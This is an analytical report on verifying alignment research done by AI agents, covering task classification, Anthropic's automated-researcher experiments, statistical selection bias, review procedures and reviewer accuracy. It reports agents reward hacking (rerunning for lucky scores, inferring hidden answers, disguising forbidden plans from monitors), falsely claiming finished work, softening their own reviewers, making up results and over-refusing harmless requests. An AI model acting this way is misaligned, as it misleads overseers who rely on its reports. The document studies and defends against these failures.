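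Agents also seem to make more mistakes where checking is weakest. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on tasks that are larger, harder or hard to check with a program. This is Greenblatt's own experience, not a controlled measurement. If the pattern holds generally, errors are more likely on the same tasks where they are more likely to be missed, so multiplying the average chances of the two would understate the expected harm from the worst tasks.

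### Classifying a project to reduce deception

Suppose a developer asks agents to find a training method that makes the next model less deceptive. The table divides this project into eight steps. The labels are judgements, and another reviewer might reasonably change one or two.

| Step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Define deception | Fuzzy | Experts may disagree about flattery, role play and misleading omissions, but they can test a definition against examples. |
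| Choose benchmarks | Hard-to-supervise fuzzy | A benchmark can look sensible and still miss how the model deceives people in use. |
| Write the training code | Crisp | Tests and known results show whether the code does what its specification requires. |
| Build the training data | Fuzzy | People can judge most single examples, but may disagree about what the whole set will teach. |
| Run the training and tests | Crisp | Logs show which settings the agents used, and another team can repeat the run. |
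| Interpret the results | Fuzzy | Several explanations may fit the same scores, though further experiments can rule some out. |
| Judge transfer to stronger models | Hard-to-supervise fuzzy | The stronger model may not exist yet, and experience with weaker ones may mislead everyone in the same way. |
| Recommend whether to use the method | Hard-to-supervise fuzzy | Reviewers must combine pieces of evidence that may share a mistake, and a bad recommendation may look well supported. |

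Suppose the rate of deceptive answers on a set of benchmarks falls from 12% to 4%. If the scoring rule is fixed, anyone with access to the model and the tests can repeat the count. But the rate might have fallen because the model deceives people less often, recognises the tests, or deceives in ways that the scoring misses. Researchers can try to separate these explanations by writing new scenarios and reading transcripts. They cannot run these checks on a stronger model that nobody has trained yet, which is why the interpretation of a result and its transfer to future models have different labels.

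The wording of a claim can also change whether it counts as crisp or fuzzy. Within a single sentence of its report, an agent can move from the crisp claim that "the method lowers the deception rate on these four benchmarks, in models up to this size" to the fuzzy claim that "the method makes models more honest." A reviewer should ask for the two claims separately and for the evidence that connects them.

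Only two of the eight steps, the coding and the runs, are crisp, but they might well produce most of the files. A reviewer who sampled files at random would then see mainly the work that is easiest to check. The decision to use the method, however, depended on the choice of benchmarks, the judgement about transfer and the final recommendation.

### Leike's case for making research measurable

Developers would have less to worry about if they could train agents to do hard fuzzy tasks well. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that his team at Anthropic made little progress on such tasks in 2025, even though its work on scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI) focused on them for a good part of the year. The team does not really know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has trusted answers do not benefit from reasoning, so its techniques have little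 to improve. If so, the fuzzy tasks that researchers can most easily study may be poor stand-ins for the ones they need agents to perform.

Leike accepts that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, but he does not think that developers must solve such tasks in general before automating much of it. In many areas, he argues, researchers have already made progress measurable. One example is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. Researchers score it by the performance gap recovered:

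PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak model's answers, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. Leike says the same measure works for scalable oversight and for eliciting a model's knowledge without human labels. For models in production, he relies on automated auditing. For other tasks, he suggests that researchers could write a rubric, let agents optimise against it, and revise it until it is so hard to game that the agents produce something interesting.

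He also suggests ways to handle research taste. Developers could collect examples of good taste for training, or let agents try many ideas, including ones an experienced researcher would reject, and then filter the findings. If taste can't be automated at all, automating the engineering would still let human researchers get far more done.

A measure makes one part of the work crisp, but people must still judge what the measure shows. In a 2024 talk, Leike described strong models that did clearly better than the weak models supervising them on a range of language tasks, but only slightly better on reward modelling, the use he cared about most. He said that anyone who had seen only the first set of results would have expected the method to work much better than it did. One reader of his 2026 essay argues more generally that researchers can compute PGR but that it does not reflect the hard problem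 they are trying to study. Leike's list therefore shows that agents have something to optimise in these areas, but not that the areas are crisp.

### Judgement inside crisp tasks

Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, raised a different objection in the comments on *Alignment is not solved*. He shares Leike's optimism about AI speeding up alignment research in the near term. But he thinks that asking whether models can perform fuzzy tasks well enough on average misses a more serious obstacle, which has three parts.

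Pfau's first concern is correlated errors, which also limit what replication by copies of one model can show. If a few closely related models do most of the research, the whole field may share a subtle failure. Leike agreed that this was a concern. He expects a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. When those people notice a repeated error, they can change the agents' instructions to avoid it.

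That reply works for errors people can recognise, but it is less convincing for hard-to-supervise tasks, where reviewers may share the agents' mistake or find the wrong answer persuasive.

Pfau's second concern is that fuzzy judgement runs through the whole research process, so nobody can audit it as a separate module. An agent that writes a new codebase decides how to structure the code so that others can follow it, what to plot, and which patterns are interesting enough to report. This matters for the table above because every long crisp task contains dozens of such choices. Leike's remedies depend on people finding and checking these judgements, but Pfau thinks there are too many to check.

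Leike agreed that there are many judgement calls, but answered that most arguably do not matter much. He also conceded that getting models to perform better on fuzzy tasks is one of the weakest points of the plan, and said he would like more people to work on it.

He is probably right about most of the calls, but a reviewer still has to find the few that matter. If four of an agent's 200 small choices could change the conclusion, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has about a 65% chance of seeing none of the four. Some important choices also look trivial. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. A minor choice can also become a major one if every copy of an agent makes it the same way across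 a hundred experiments.

Leike's answer is strongest when people can trace a conclusion back to the choices behind it. They can then change those choices one at a time, such as the threshold for calling an answer deceptive, and see whether the conclusion still holds. This does not help with choices that nobody noticed or recorded.

The third concern is that fuzzy judgements will become less reliable. Pfau argues that human writing currently connects fuzzy work to work that people can verify. For instance, mathematicians explain their proofs in ordinary language as well as in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, so a model can learn how a good explanation relates to a correct proof. Once models surpass human ability, they will have fewer such examples, and data about which outputs people prefer will shape more of their judgement. Pfau considers preference data a much less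 reliable basis for training.

Leike, who was not sure he had understood this point, replied that a human-level automated researcher does not need to generalise far beyond human ability, because developers can collect examples from alignment researchers doing the same work. He said it is unclear how to go much further, but that this will be for the automated researcher to work out.

Pfau then restated the worry as models being too good in ways nobody can explain. A new doctoral student mostly follows earlier work and does calculations, while an experienced scientist relies on taste, a sense of what is worth doing that is hard to put into words. An agent that produces many papers' worth of work in a week might acquire taste quickly. People would then have to let the agent direct the research using a taste they cannot inspect, or insist on choices they understand and lose much of the speed.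 Leike's reply about human-level data does not settle this, because the agent would acquire its taste from its own research after training on human examples.

### Why benchmarks contain little fuzzy work

Benchmark results give an incomplete picture of how well agents handle these judgements. *Benchmarking real work*, a post about software engineering, calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because its goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether the agent reached it. Benchmark designers tend to leave out fuzzy tasks because they need tasks they can grade easily and repeatedly. Long projects probably contain more fuzzy work than short ones, so the omission is worst for the tasks that most resemble research. The post applies this criticism to HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses to estimate the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

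Models also tend to do best on tasks where they can check their own progress, partly because such tasks suit reinforcement learning. Being easy to check therefore makes a task both easier to benchmark and easier for a model to learn. Suppose half of real research is crisp and half fuzzy, and an agent succeeds on 80% of the crisp tasks and 30% of the fuzzy ones. Its true success rate is 55%, but it would score 75% on a benchmark with 90% crisp tasks.

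These figures are invented, and the post's evidence that models do worse on tasks people grade by hand is anecdotal. As a remedy, the author proposes turning engineers' finished work into new test tasks, since someone who has just done a job can quickly judge an agent's attempt at it. The author concedes that strategy documents and exploratory research would still be hard to grade. Choosing a metric or a research direction is more like this work than like most software tasks.

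Adding fuzzy tasks to a benchmark does not guarantee a meaningful score. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) examined benchmarks for following complex instructions and found that they covered too little of the complexity of real instructions, that results depended on how the instructions were phrased, and that the metrics were inconsistent and hard to compare. A low score might reflect the test's wording as much as the model's ability.

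Some tasks look impossible to check only because no model can yet attempt them properly. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports how 12 models spanning three years performed on one research-reproduction task. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked unverifiable then. Developers should therefore reconsider how well a task can be checked when a new model arrives. Better attempts may make some tasks measurable for the first time, while errors on other tasks may become too subtle for reviewers to notice.

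## Checking results that a benchmark can score

Anthropic has published two experiments in which AI agents did alignment research that a program could score. In both, the agents beat human researchers on the chosen scores, but some agents gained points without solving the problem. The experiments show in some detail how much clear success criteria help a reviewer and which errors a good score can hide.

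### Nine agents and one score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem of weak-to-strong generalisation. The agents had to train a strong model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) using the often mistaken answers of a weak model with 0.5 billion, without seeing the correct ones. In the main task, a model had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared code and findings with one another. A separate server held the correct answers and returned a score for each set of predictions.

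The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), the fraction of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling that the student closed. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean the student was right 64.6% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean it was right 79.4% of the time. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

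A narrow gap between the weak model and the ceiling makes PGR less reliable, because the formula divides by that gap. One point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.2 when it is 5 points. Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing a pair of models with a substantial gap, but a reviewer should still ask for the raw accuracies behind any PGR.

The agents developed their methods on chat preferences, so the researchers could test whether the methods also worked on two other tasks. In these, a model had to judge whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code was correct. The researchers allowed changes to a method's settings but not to the method itself. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The second-best scored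 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. That method relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before training, which were much less accurate for code.

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the weak model's answers is to be wrong, then corrects the doubtful ones using the strong model's own preferences. The held-out score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they saw no clear improvement because they tried only one simple way of eliciting the strong model's preferences.

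The method tested in production had a PGR of 0.78, according to Wen and colleagues, so the trial doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have done better. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's gains had vanished in production, and Anthropic's summary also calls the tested method the agents' most effective.

The agents also engaged in four kinds of reward hacking:

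- They exploited accidental patterns in the data that hinted at the right answers.
- They repeated runs from different random starting points and kept the luckiest.
- They inferred some hidden answers from the scores that the server returned.
- They found answers by a route that bypassed both the weak and the strong model.

The researchers had predicted none of these hacks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the experiment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

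Testing on questions that differed from the training ones did not solve the problem either. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data still did well, presumably because both sets of questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues replaced the single score with a separate set of benchmarks for each of ten alignment failures. The failures included deception, sycophancy, making claims unsupported by a source, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules). The target models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, after other agents had surveyed the literature. Each method was a program that trained the target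 model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents were not allowed to train it on their own answers or those of any stronger model.

Three to five benchmarks set the score for each failure. The agents knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the test questions. As with PGR, the authors measured how much of a gap each method closed:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

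The baseline is the untrained target model's score, and a perfect score is 1, or 100%. If a model starts at 60% on an honesty benchmark and reaches 90%, it has closed 75% of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, but some of these benchmarks were more demanding than others. For prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, the held-out test put the model in a new setting, as an agent with tools. For power seeking, the test used new games from a benchmark that the agents had already optimised against, so success there is weaker evidence of a general change.

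The next check used Petri, an open-source tool for automated auditing, to test the models in newly invented scenarios. Conversations lasted one, three or five turns, and the judge model scored the worst behaviour in each. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had used.

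For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of search on average. But the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not see its score and try again, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. The scoring was also harsh on single attempts, because an idea received zero if even one benchmark did not improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues see the results as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would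 refine them.

Anthropic's averages for deception aren't directly comparable. The agents averaged 85% of the gap closed, counting only the best method from each of several runs, while the human researchers averaged 20%, counting all their proposals. Anthropic says that Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed well over half of the gap.

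After each run, a monitor read the records of the agents' work, including their reasoning. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as attempts to cheat, some of which fell into more than one category. In 26, an agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, an agent built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods reported in the paper.

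The 2.4% counts only the attempts the monitor found, and the monitor ran on the same model as the researchers it was checking. If it missed half the attempts, the true rate would be about 5%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

The study's claims narrowed between versions. In the original on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later paper's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and the paper's text refers to benchmarks and evaluations chosen in advance. The narrower wording is more accurate because human and AI judgement still affected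 the result. People chose the benchmarks, and language models graded the answers on some of them.

### Why the winner of a long search looks too good

Even if no agent cheats, the best score from a long search is likely to be too high. Every score depends partly on luck, and the method that scores highest among many was probably luckier than most. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison with human researchers.

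Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each score includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of 150 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 2 × 2.65 = 5.3 points better than the average method, although it is no better. The table gives the expected lead for other numbers of attempts.

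| Equally good methods tried | Expected lead of the highest score over the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |
| 150 | 5.3 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |

The lead grows slowly with the number of attempts but in direct proportion to the noise, so more precise tests help more than a shorter search. Noise could be higher than the assumed 2 points. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks had about 200 questions each on average. For a model that passes half of them, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points. If the untrained model also scored 50%, that becomes 7 points in the share of the gap closed, though combining several benchmarks reduces it.

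Real methods differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations q and n, the genuine part is on average

q² / (q² + n²)

If the methods' true quality has a standard deviation of 4 points (q = 4) and the measurement noise has one of 2 points (n = 2), the best of 150 methods appears to beat the average by about 12 points, of which about 9.5 are real. With q = 1 and the same noise, it appears to beat the average by about 6 points, of which only about 1.2 are real. The second case may be common in automated research because agents tend to converge on similar ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used one published technique, so luck may have decided much of the ranking among them.

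Luck of this size cannot explain why the best method in the main run closed 82% of the gap on deception, but it could easily determine which of several good methods ranks first. It can also make a search look more productive than it is, because the best score so far can never fall. In the example with equally good methods, the best score would rise by about 2 points between the 10th attempt and the 150th through luck alone.

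An agent can exploit this effect deliberately. If it submits one method five times and keeps the highest score, it gains about 2.3 points on average under the same noise. Most of the cheating that Chen and colleagues found was of this kind, and it also happens outside Anthropic. Arcadia Impact's *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which one agent decided that the held-out score was mostly noise, then submitted more than ten near-identical configurations in a row. The human researcher, who knew the task well, had reported that all the agents stayed focused and did valuable work. The scores had risen steadily throughout, with no sign of a problem.

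Human choices can introduce the same bias. In the April study, agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test set became a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. The PGR of 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, although adjusting the settings there allowed a little more selection. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen one with Petri and on larger models. They therefore treat the held-out benchmark as part of the selection process and Petri, which they did not use for selection, as the final test.

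### When a higher score stops meaning safer behaviour

New test data can correct for luck, but researchers still need to know whether the benchmark measures the behaviour they care about. Chen and colleagues checked this for two failures by auditing methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Petri's judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
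|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement in behaviour came in the lower half of the leaderboard. Beyond that point, the benchmarks may have been unable to guide further improvement, or the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. Behaviour may also have kept improving too slowly to detect with only four methods per failure. In any case, a reviewer has little reason to prefer the top method to a simpler one a few places below it. The model trained with the lowest-ranked deception method behaved worse in the audit than the untrained model, even though the method had a positive benchmark score.

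A model can also score well by becoming less useful. In a further experiment, agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, using Petri to score the results. The highest-scoring version reached 48 out of 100, but the authors rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often than the original model. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Excessive refusal played a part in 69 of the 73 rejections.

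Some failures have no benchmark because they are too rare or too new. Others may appear only during work that lasts for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a released model would normally go through. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that optimisation pressure concentrates agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

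One of Arcadia Impact's runs suggests that a poor metric can be worse than none. The agents had to give a model a behaviour that further training would not remove, and their methods reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then designed their own harder tests and produced a correct and useful result, which Arcadia Impact considers by far the best of its three case studies. A repeat of the run went much the same way. But when agents design their own tests, somebody has to judge whether those tests are good, and the work is no longer a crisp task.

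### A procedure for scored results

A reviewer can combine the safeguards from these studies into a procedure, in roughly the order in which the research happens.

1. Isolate the held-out data. Chen and colleagues stored theirs under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read, so its security did not depend on the agents obeying a rule. The evaluator should return only overall scores, and only when researchers need them, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. The held-out test should cover the same kind of failure in a new setting, since a new batch of similar questions may share the same accidental patterns.

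2. Use several benchmarks and combine them with a geometric mean. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three results. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0 of the gap, the geometric mean is 0, while the ordinary arithmetic mean is 0.53. A method therefore cannot make up for total failure on one benchmark with success on the others. Uneven results also count for less: 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a geometric mean of 0.43, well below the 0.6 of a method that closes 0.6 on all three. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise against a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, so on one of them the model got worse. Experiments with three jailbreak benchmarks also produced little or no average improvement on unseen tests.

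A plain geometric mean works less well with many measures, because a single measure with little room to improve can reduce the whole score to zero. In the ten-failure experiment, the score was the share of measures that improved multiplied by the geometric mean of those improvements. Closing 40% of the gap on five measures scores 0.2, the same as closing 20% on all ten. Any method that made one measure significantly worse was rejected.

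3. Check that the model has kept its other abilities. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of these fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, the check would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every method still passed. Ten falls out of ten are hard to put down to chance, even though each was small enough to pass by itself. Under the same rule, detecting a 5-point drop would take roughly 1,500 questions for a model that answers about half of them correctly. A reviewer should decide how large a loss is acceptable and then choose a test big enough to detect it. The check should also include harmless requests, to catch excessive refusal.

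4. Freeze the description of the method before anyone sees a result. In the August study, each agent wrote a short paper without results, setting out its reasoning, training data and settings. The system fixed that text before training and published it unchanged beside the score, so the agent could not invent a better explanation afterwards. This does not prevent selection, because an agent can freeze 150 descriptions and draw attention to the one that did best. The reviewer therefore also needs to know how many methods the agents tried, including failures and repeats.

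5. Compare the code with the description. Chen and colleagues used one AI monitor to look for forbidden data and another to check that the code matched the paper. Any later change to the code required fresh approval. Some agents still tried to disguise what they were doing, which is why the authors also had a monitor read the full records afterwards. AI reviewers may not be good enough for this work by themselves. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduced HackBench, a benchmark on which current research agents could not locate reward hacks well enough. A person should therefore read the code of any method that developers intend to use. This is practical when only a few methods get that far, and Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than devising them would have.

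6. Repeat the winning method on new data. Researchers should train the model again from several random starting points and score it on questions that played no part in choosing the method. New starting points remove luck in the training, but only new questions remove luck in the test. The repeats are cheap compared with the search. At 30 minutes each, 150 methods take 75 hours of processor time, while ten more runs of the winner take five. The reviewer should use the average of the new runs in place of the original score, and should not choose the best of them.

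7. Test the method on larger models, and then in the system where developers plan to use it. Success on a model 4.7 times as large is encouraging, but a model with 2 billion parameters would still have fewer than 10 billion after that increase. The authors' trial on an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 came closer to real use, although the agent there could create only training data and not new training methods. If an improvement disappears at this stage, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4, researchers may have a good explanation, such as a poor way of drawing out the model's preferences. They should test that explanation with another trial before they put the method into the next model.

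## Checking results that need judgement

The checks on a scored result only work if somebody has chosen a sensible score. No program can settle whether a set of honesty tests covers the lies that matter, or whether a result from a small model will hold for a larger one, so someone has to read the work and decide. Their approval is better evidence that the work is convincing than that it is right.

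### How much approval is worth

Experts often disagree when they judge human research. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent because if each committee accepts 25 papers in 100 and they agree on only half of those, they reach different verdicts on 25.

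Reviewers also check less than their approval might suggest. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's core arguments, not to verify every line, and they take much of the rest on trust. Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do sound research. They have less such evidence about an agent, so the same text needs a closer check when an agent wrote it.

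### Why errors in AI research may be harder to spot

Developers train agents partly on human approval. This discourages mistakes that reviewers recognise, but a mistake they can't recognise gets as much approval as a correct answer. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect the remaining errors to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, and that training on the reviewer's approval removes most of the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones.

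| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 76 | 13 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 24 | 17 |

The training cut the number of errors that get past the reviewer by 29%, but it cut the number the reviewer catches by 83%. A reviewer who judged the agent by the errors they caught would think it had improved far more than it had.

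Agents also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't, such as giving a file the revealing name "scheming_test.py". Research that Bowkis and colleagues cite found that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues. A model under test might therefore work out, from details no human reviewer would think to check, that another model wrote the scenario. The resulting damage to safety tests is still a prediction.

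The volume of AI research makes each of these problems worse. Agents can already write more than their supervisors can read closely. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers under pressure to catch a smaller share of errors, and cite a review of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

They also worry that the methods that align a future superintelligence might depend on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns that a model has learned from more data than anyone could read. Nobody could then find the errors by following the argument. For now, people can follow most of what agents produce, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

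The evidence so far shows that agents make many errors of judgement, but not that reviewers miss a larger share of these than of human errors. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often reviewers catch errors in AI-written and human-written work of similar difficulty.

### When an agent invents its own metric

A metric that an agent proposes is a research output, so it may contain the kind of flaw that reviewers tend to miss. If the agent then optimises for that metric, the rising score looks like independent confirmation that the work is going well.

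An agent might propose measuring a model's honesty by the share of its answers that contain no false statements. A model that makes false statements in 20 of 100 answers would score 80%. If further training teaches it to give vague replies to 15 of those 20 questions, its score rises to 95%, although users are no better informed and the model may still be hiding what it knows.

People and agents can both design bad metrics, and in the published experiments people have mostly chosen them. Agents can also invent good ones, as they did in Arcadia Impact's best run. The danger is approving a metric because it sounds sensible and then treating the score as proof.

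A reviewer can test the metric before any agent optimises against it. One way is to score models with known faults, such as a model organism trained to mislead by omission. If that model gets a high honesty score, the metric is missing something. However, this test can only reveal blind spots for faults that somebody thought to build into the models. Researchers can also have a second person or a different AI model write another metric without seeing the first, and hold the new metric back until the end. If the first score rises from 80% to 95% while the second does not change, the improvement may be specific to the first metric.

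### What current agents get wrong

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions that human researchers had already spent months answering. They took one central question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how a language model's personas (the characters it can adopt) are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

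The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, they had six days, $3,000 for model use, and rented processors. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help. But the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Most of the criticism was about judgement. On the second question, the agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within fourteen hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist, a step the grader called "a huge leap". The same leap could do more harm in safety research, where people often hope to find nothing. An agent would make a similar mistake if it tried six tests for deception, found no deception and declared the model honest.

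AI reviewers noticed many of the problems that the human graders raised. In up to fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. The reviews were also too mild, usually giving a "weak reject", and they listed the most serious objections among many minor ones. When outside reviewing tools disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

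Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when their experiments failed to support them. The researchers found five cases of a subagent making up or misreporting results, and the supervising agent caught each one before the final draft. The agents' papers were poor, but an expert could see their faults, so they are evidence of weak judgement rather than of errors that escape review.

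Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose this as a possible bias. But when the researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software, both from OpenAI, most of the same failures appeared.

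Greenblatt had a worse experience, which he described for Redwood Research in April 2026. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published result, and it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this. When he asked an agent that had done this whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not, so asking is an easy first check. Opus 4.6 had the same fault to a lesser degree.

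Greenblatt found separate AI reviewers useful in straightforward cases but easy to mislead in harder ones. Misleading write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that an agent had succeeded, occasionally even when the reviewers' instructions named the exact kind of cheating the agent had used. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews. Runs in which the agent cheated could also look better than runs that achieved more. It would therefore make sense for a person to write the reviewer's instructions, name the kinds of cheating to look for, and have the reviewer examine the code and data before reading the agent's account of them.

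Greenblatt often works on tasks near the limit of what agents can do, so he probably sees more of these failures than most users. He gives a 70% chance that they will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but thinks similar problems will very likely persist on work that is very hard to check. Kirgis and colleagues' agents may have been more honest because they ran on a newer model and were told to double-check their subagents.

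Impossible coding tasks offer a more controlled measure, because any claim of success must be false. The rates given earlier for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 come from different tests, one counting attempts to cheat and the other counting false claims of completion. Cheating rates also depend on the instructions. *Reward Hacking* summarises results in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems by default and on 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating. On impossible tasks using a computer's graphical interface, such a prompt cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8% but raised Opus 4.6's from 24% to 31.6%, so a reviewer can't assume that telling an agent to be honest will work.

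Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the model has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results, in about 0.25% of real coding tasks by OpenAI employees. This rate is not comparable with GPT-5.5's rate of false completion, because that test used impossible tasks.

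### How many errors reviewers find

Researchers can test a checker by planting known errors in papers and counting how many it finds. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags, and precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors. When precision is low, reviewers waste time on false flags.

*Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, describes an early test by Liu and Shah, who put one technical error in each of 13 computer-science papers. Language models found seven of the errors. With so few papers, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 81%.

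*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 60 AI papers. People examined 316 possible mistakes it had flagged and confirmed 263, but they counted only 86, about 27% of the 316, as more substantive. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. The best system they tested, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, found 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis, 83% of false claims, 70% of reasoning errors and 47% of small changes to the mathematics. They found more errors by pooling the system's results from six models than by running it on any single model.

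| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| *To Err Is Human*, one AI checker | 60.0% | 83.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, best single model | 71.6% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues, six models together | 83.3% | Not measured |

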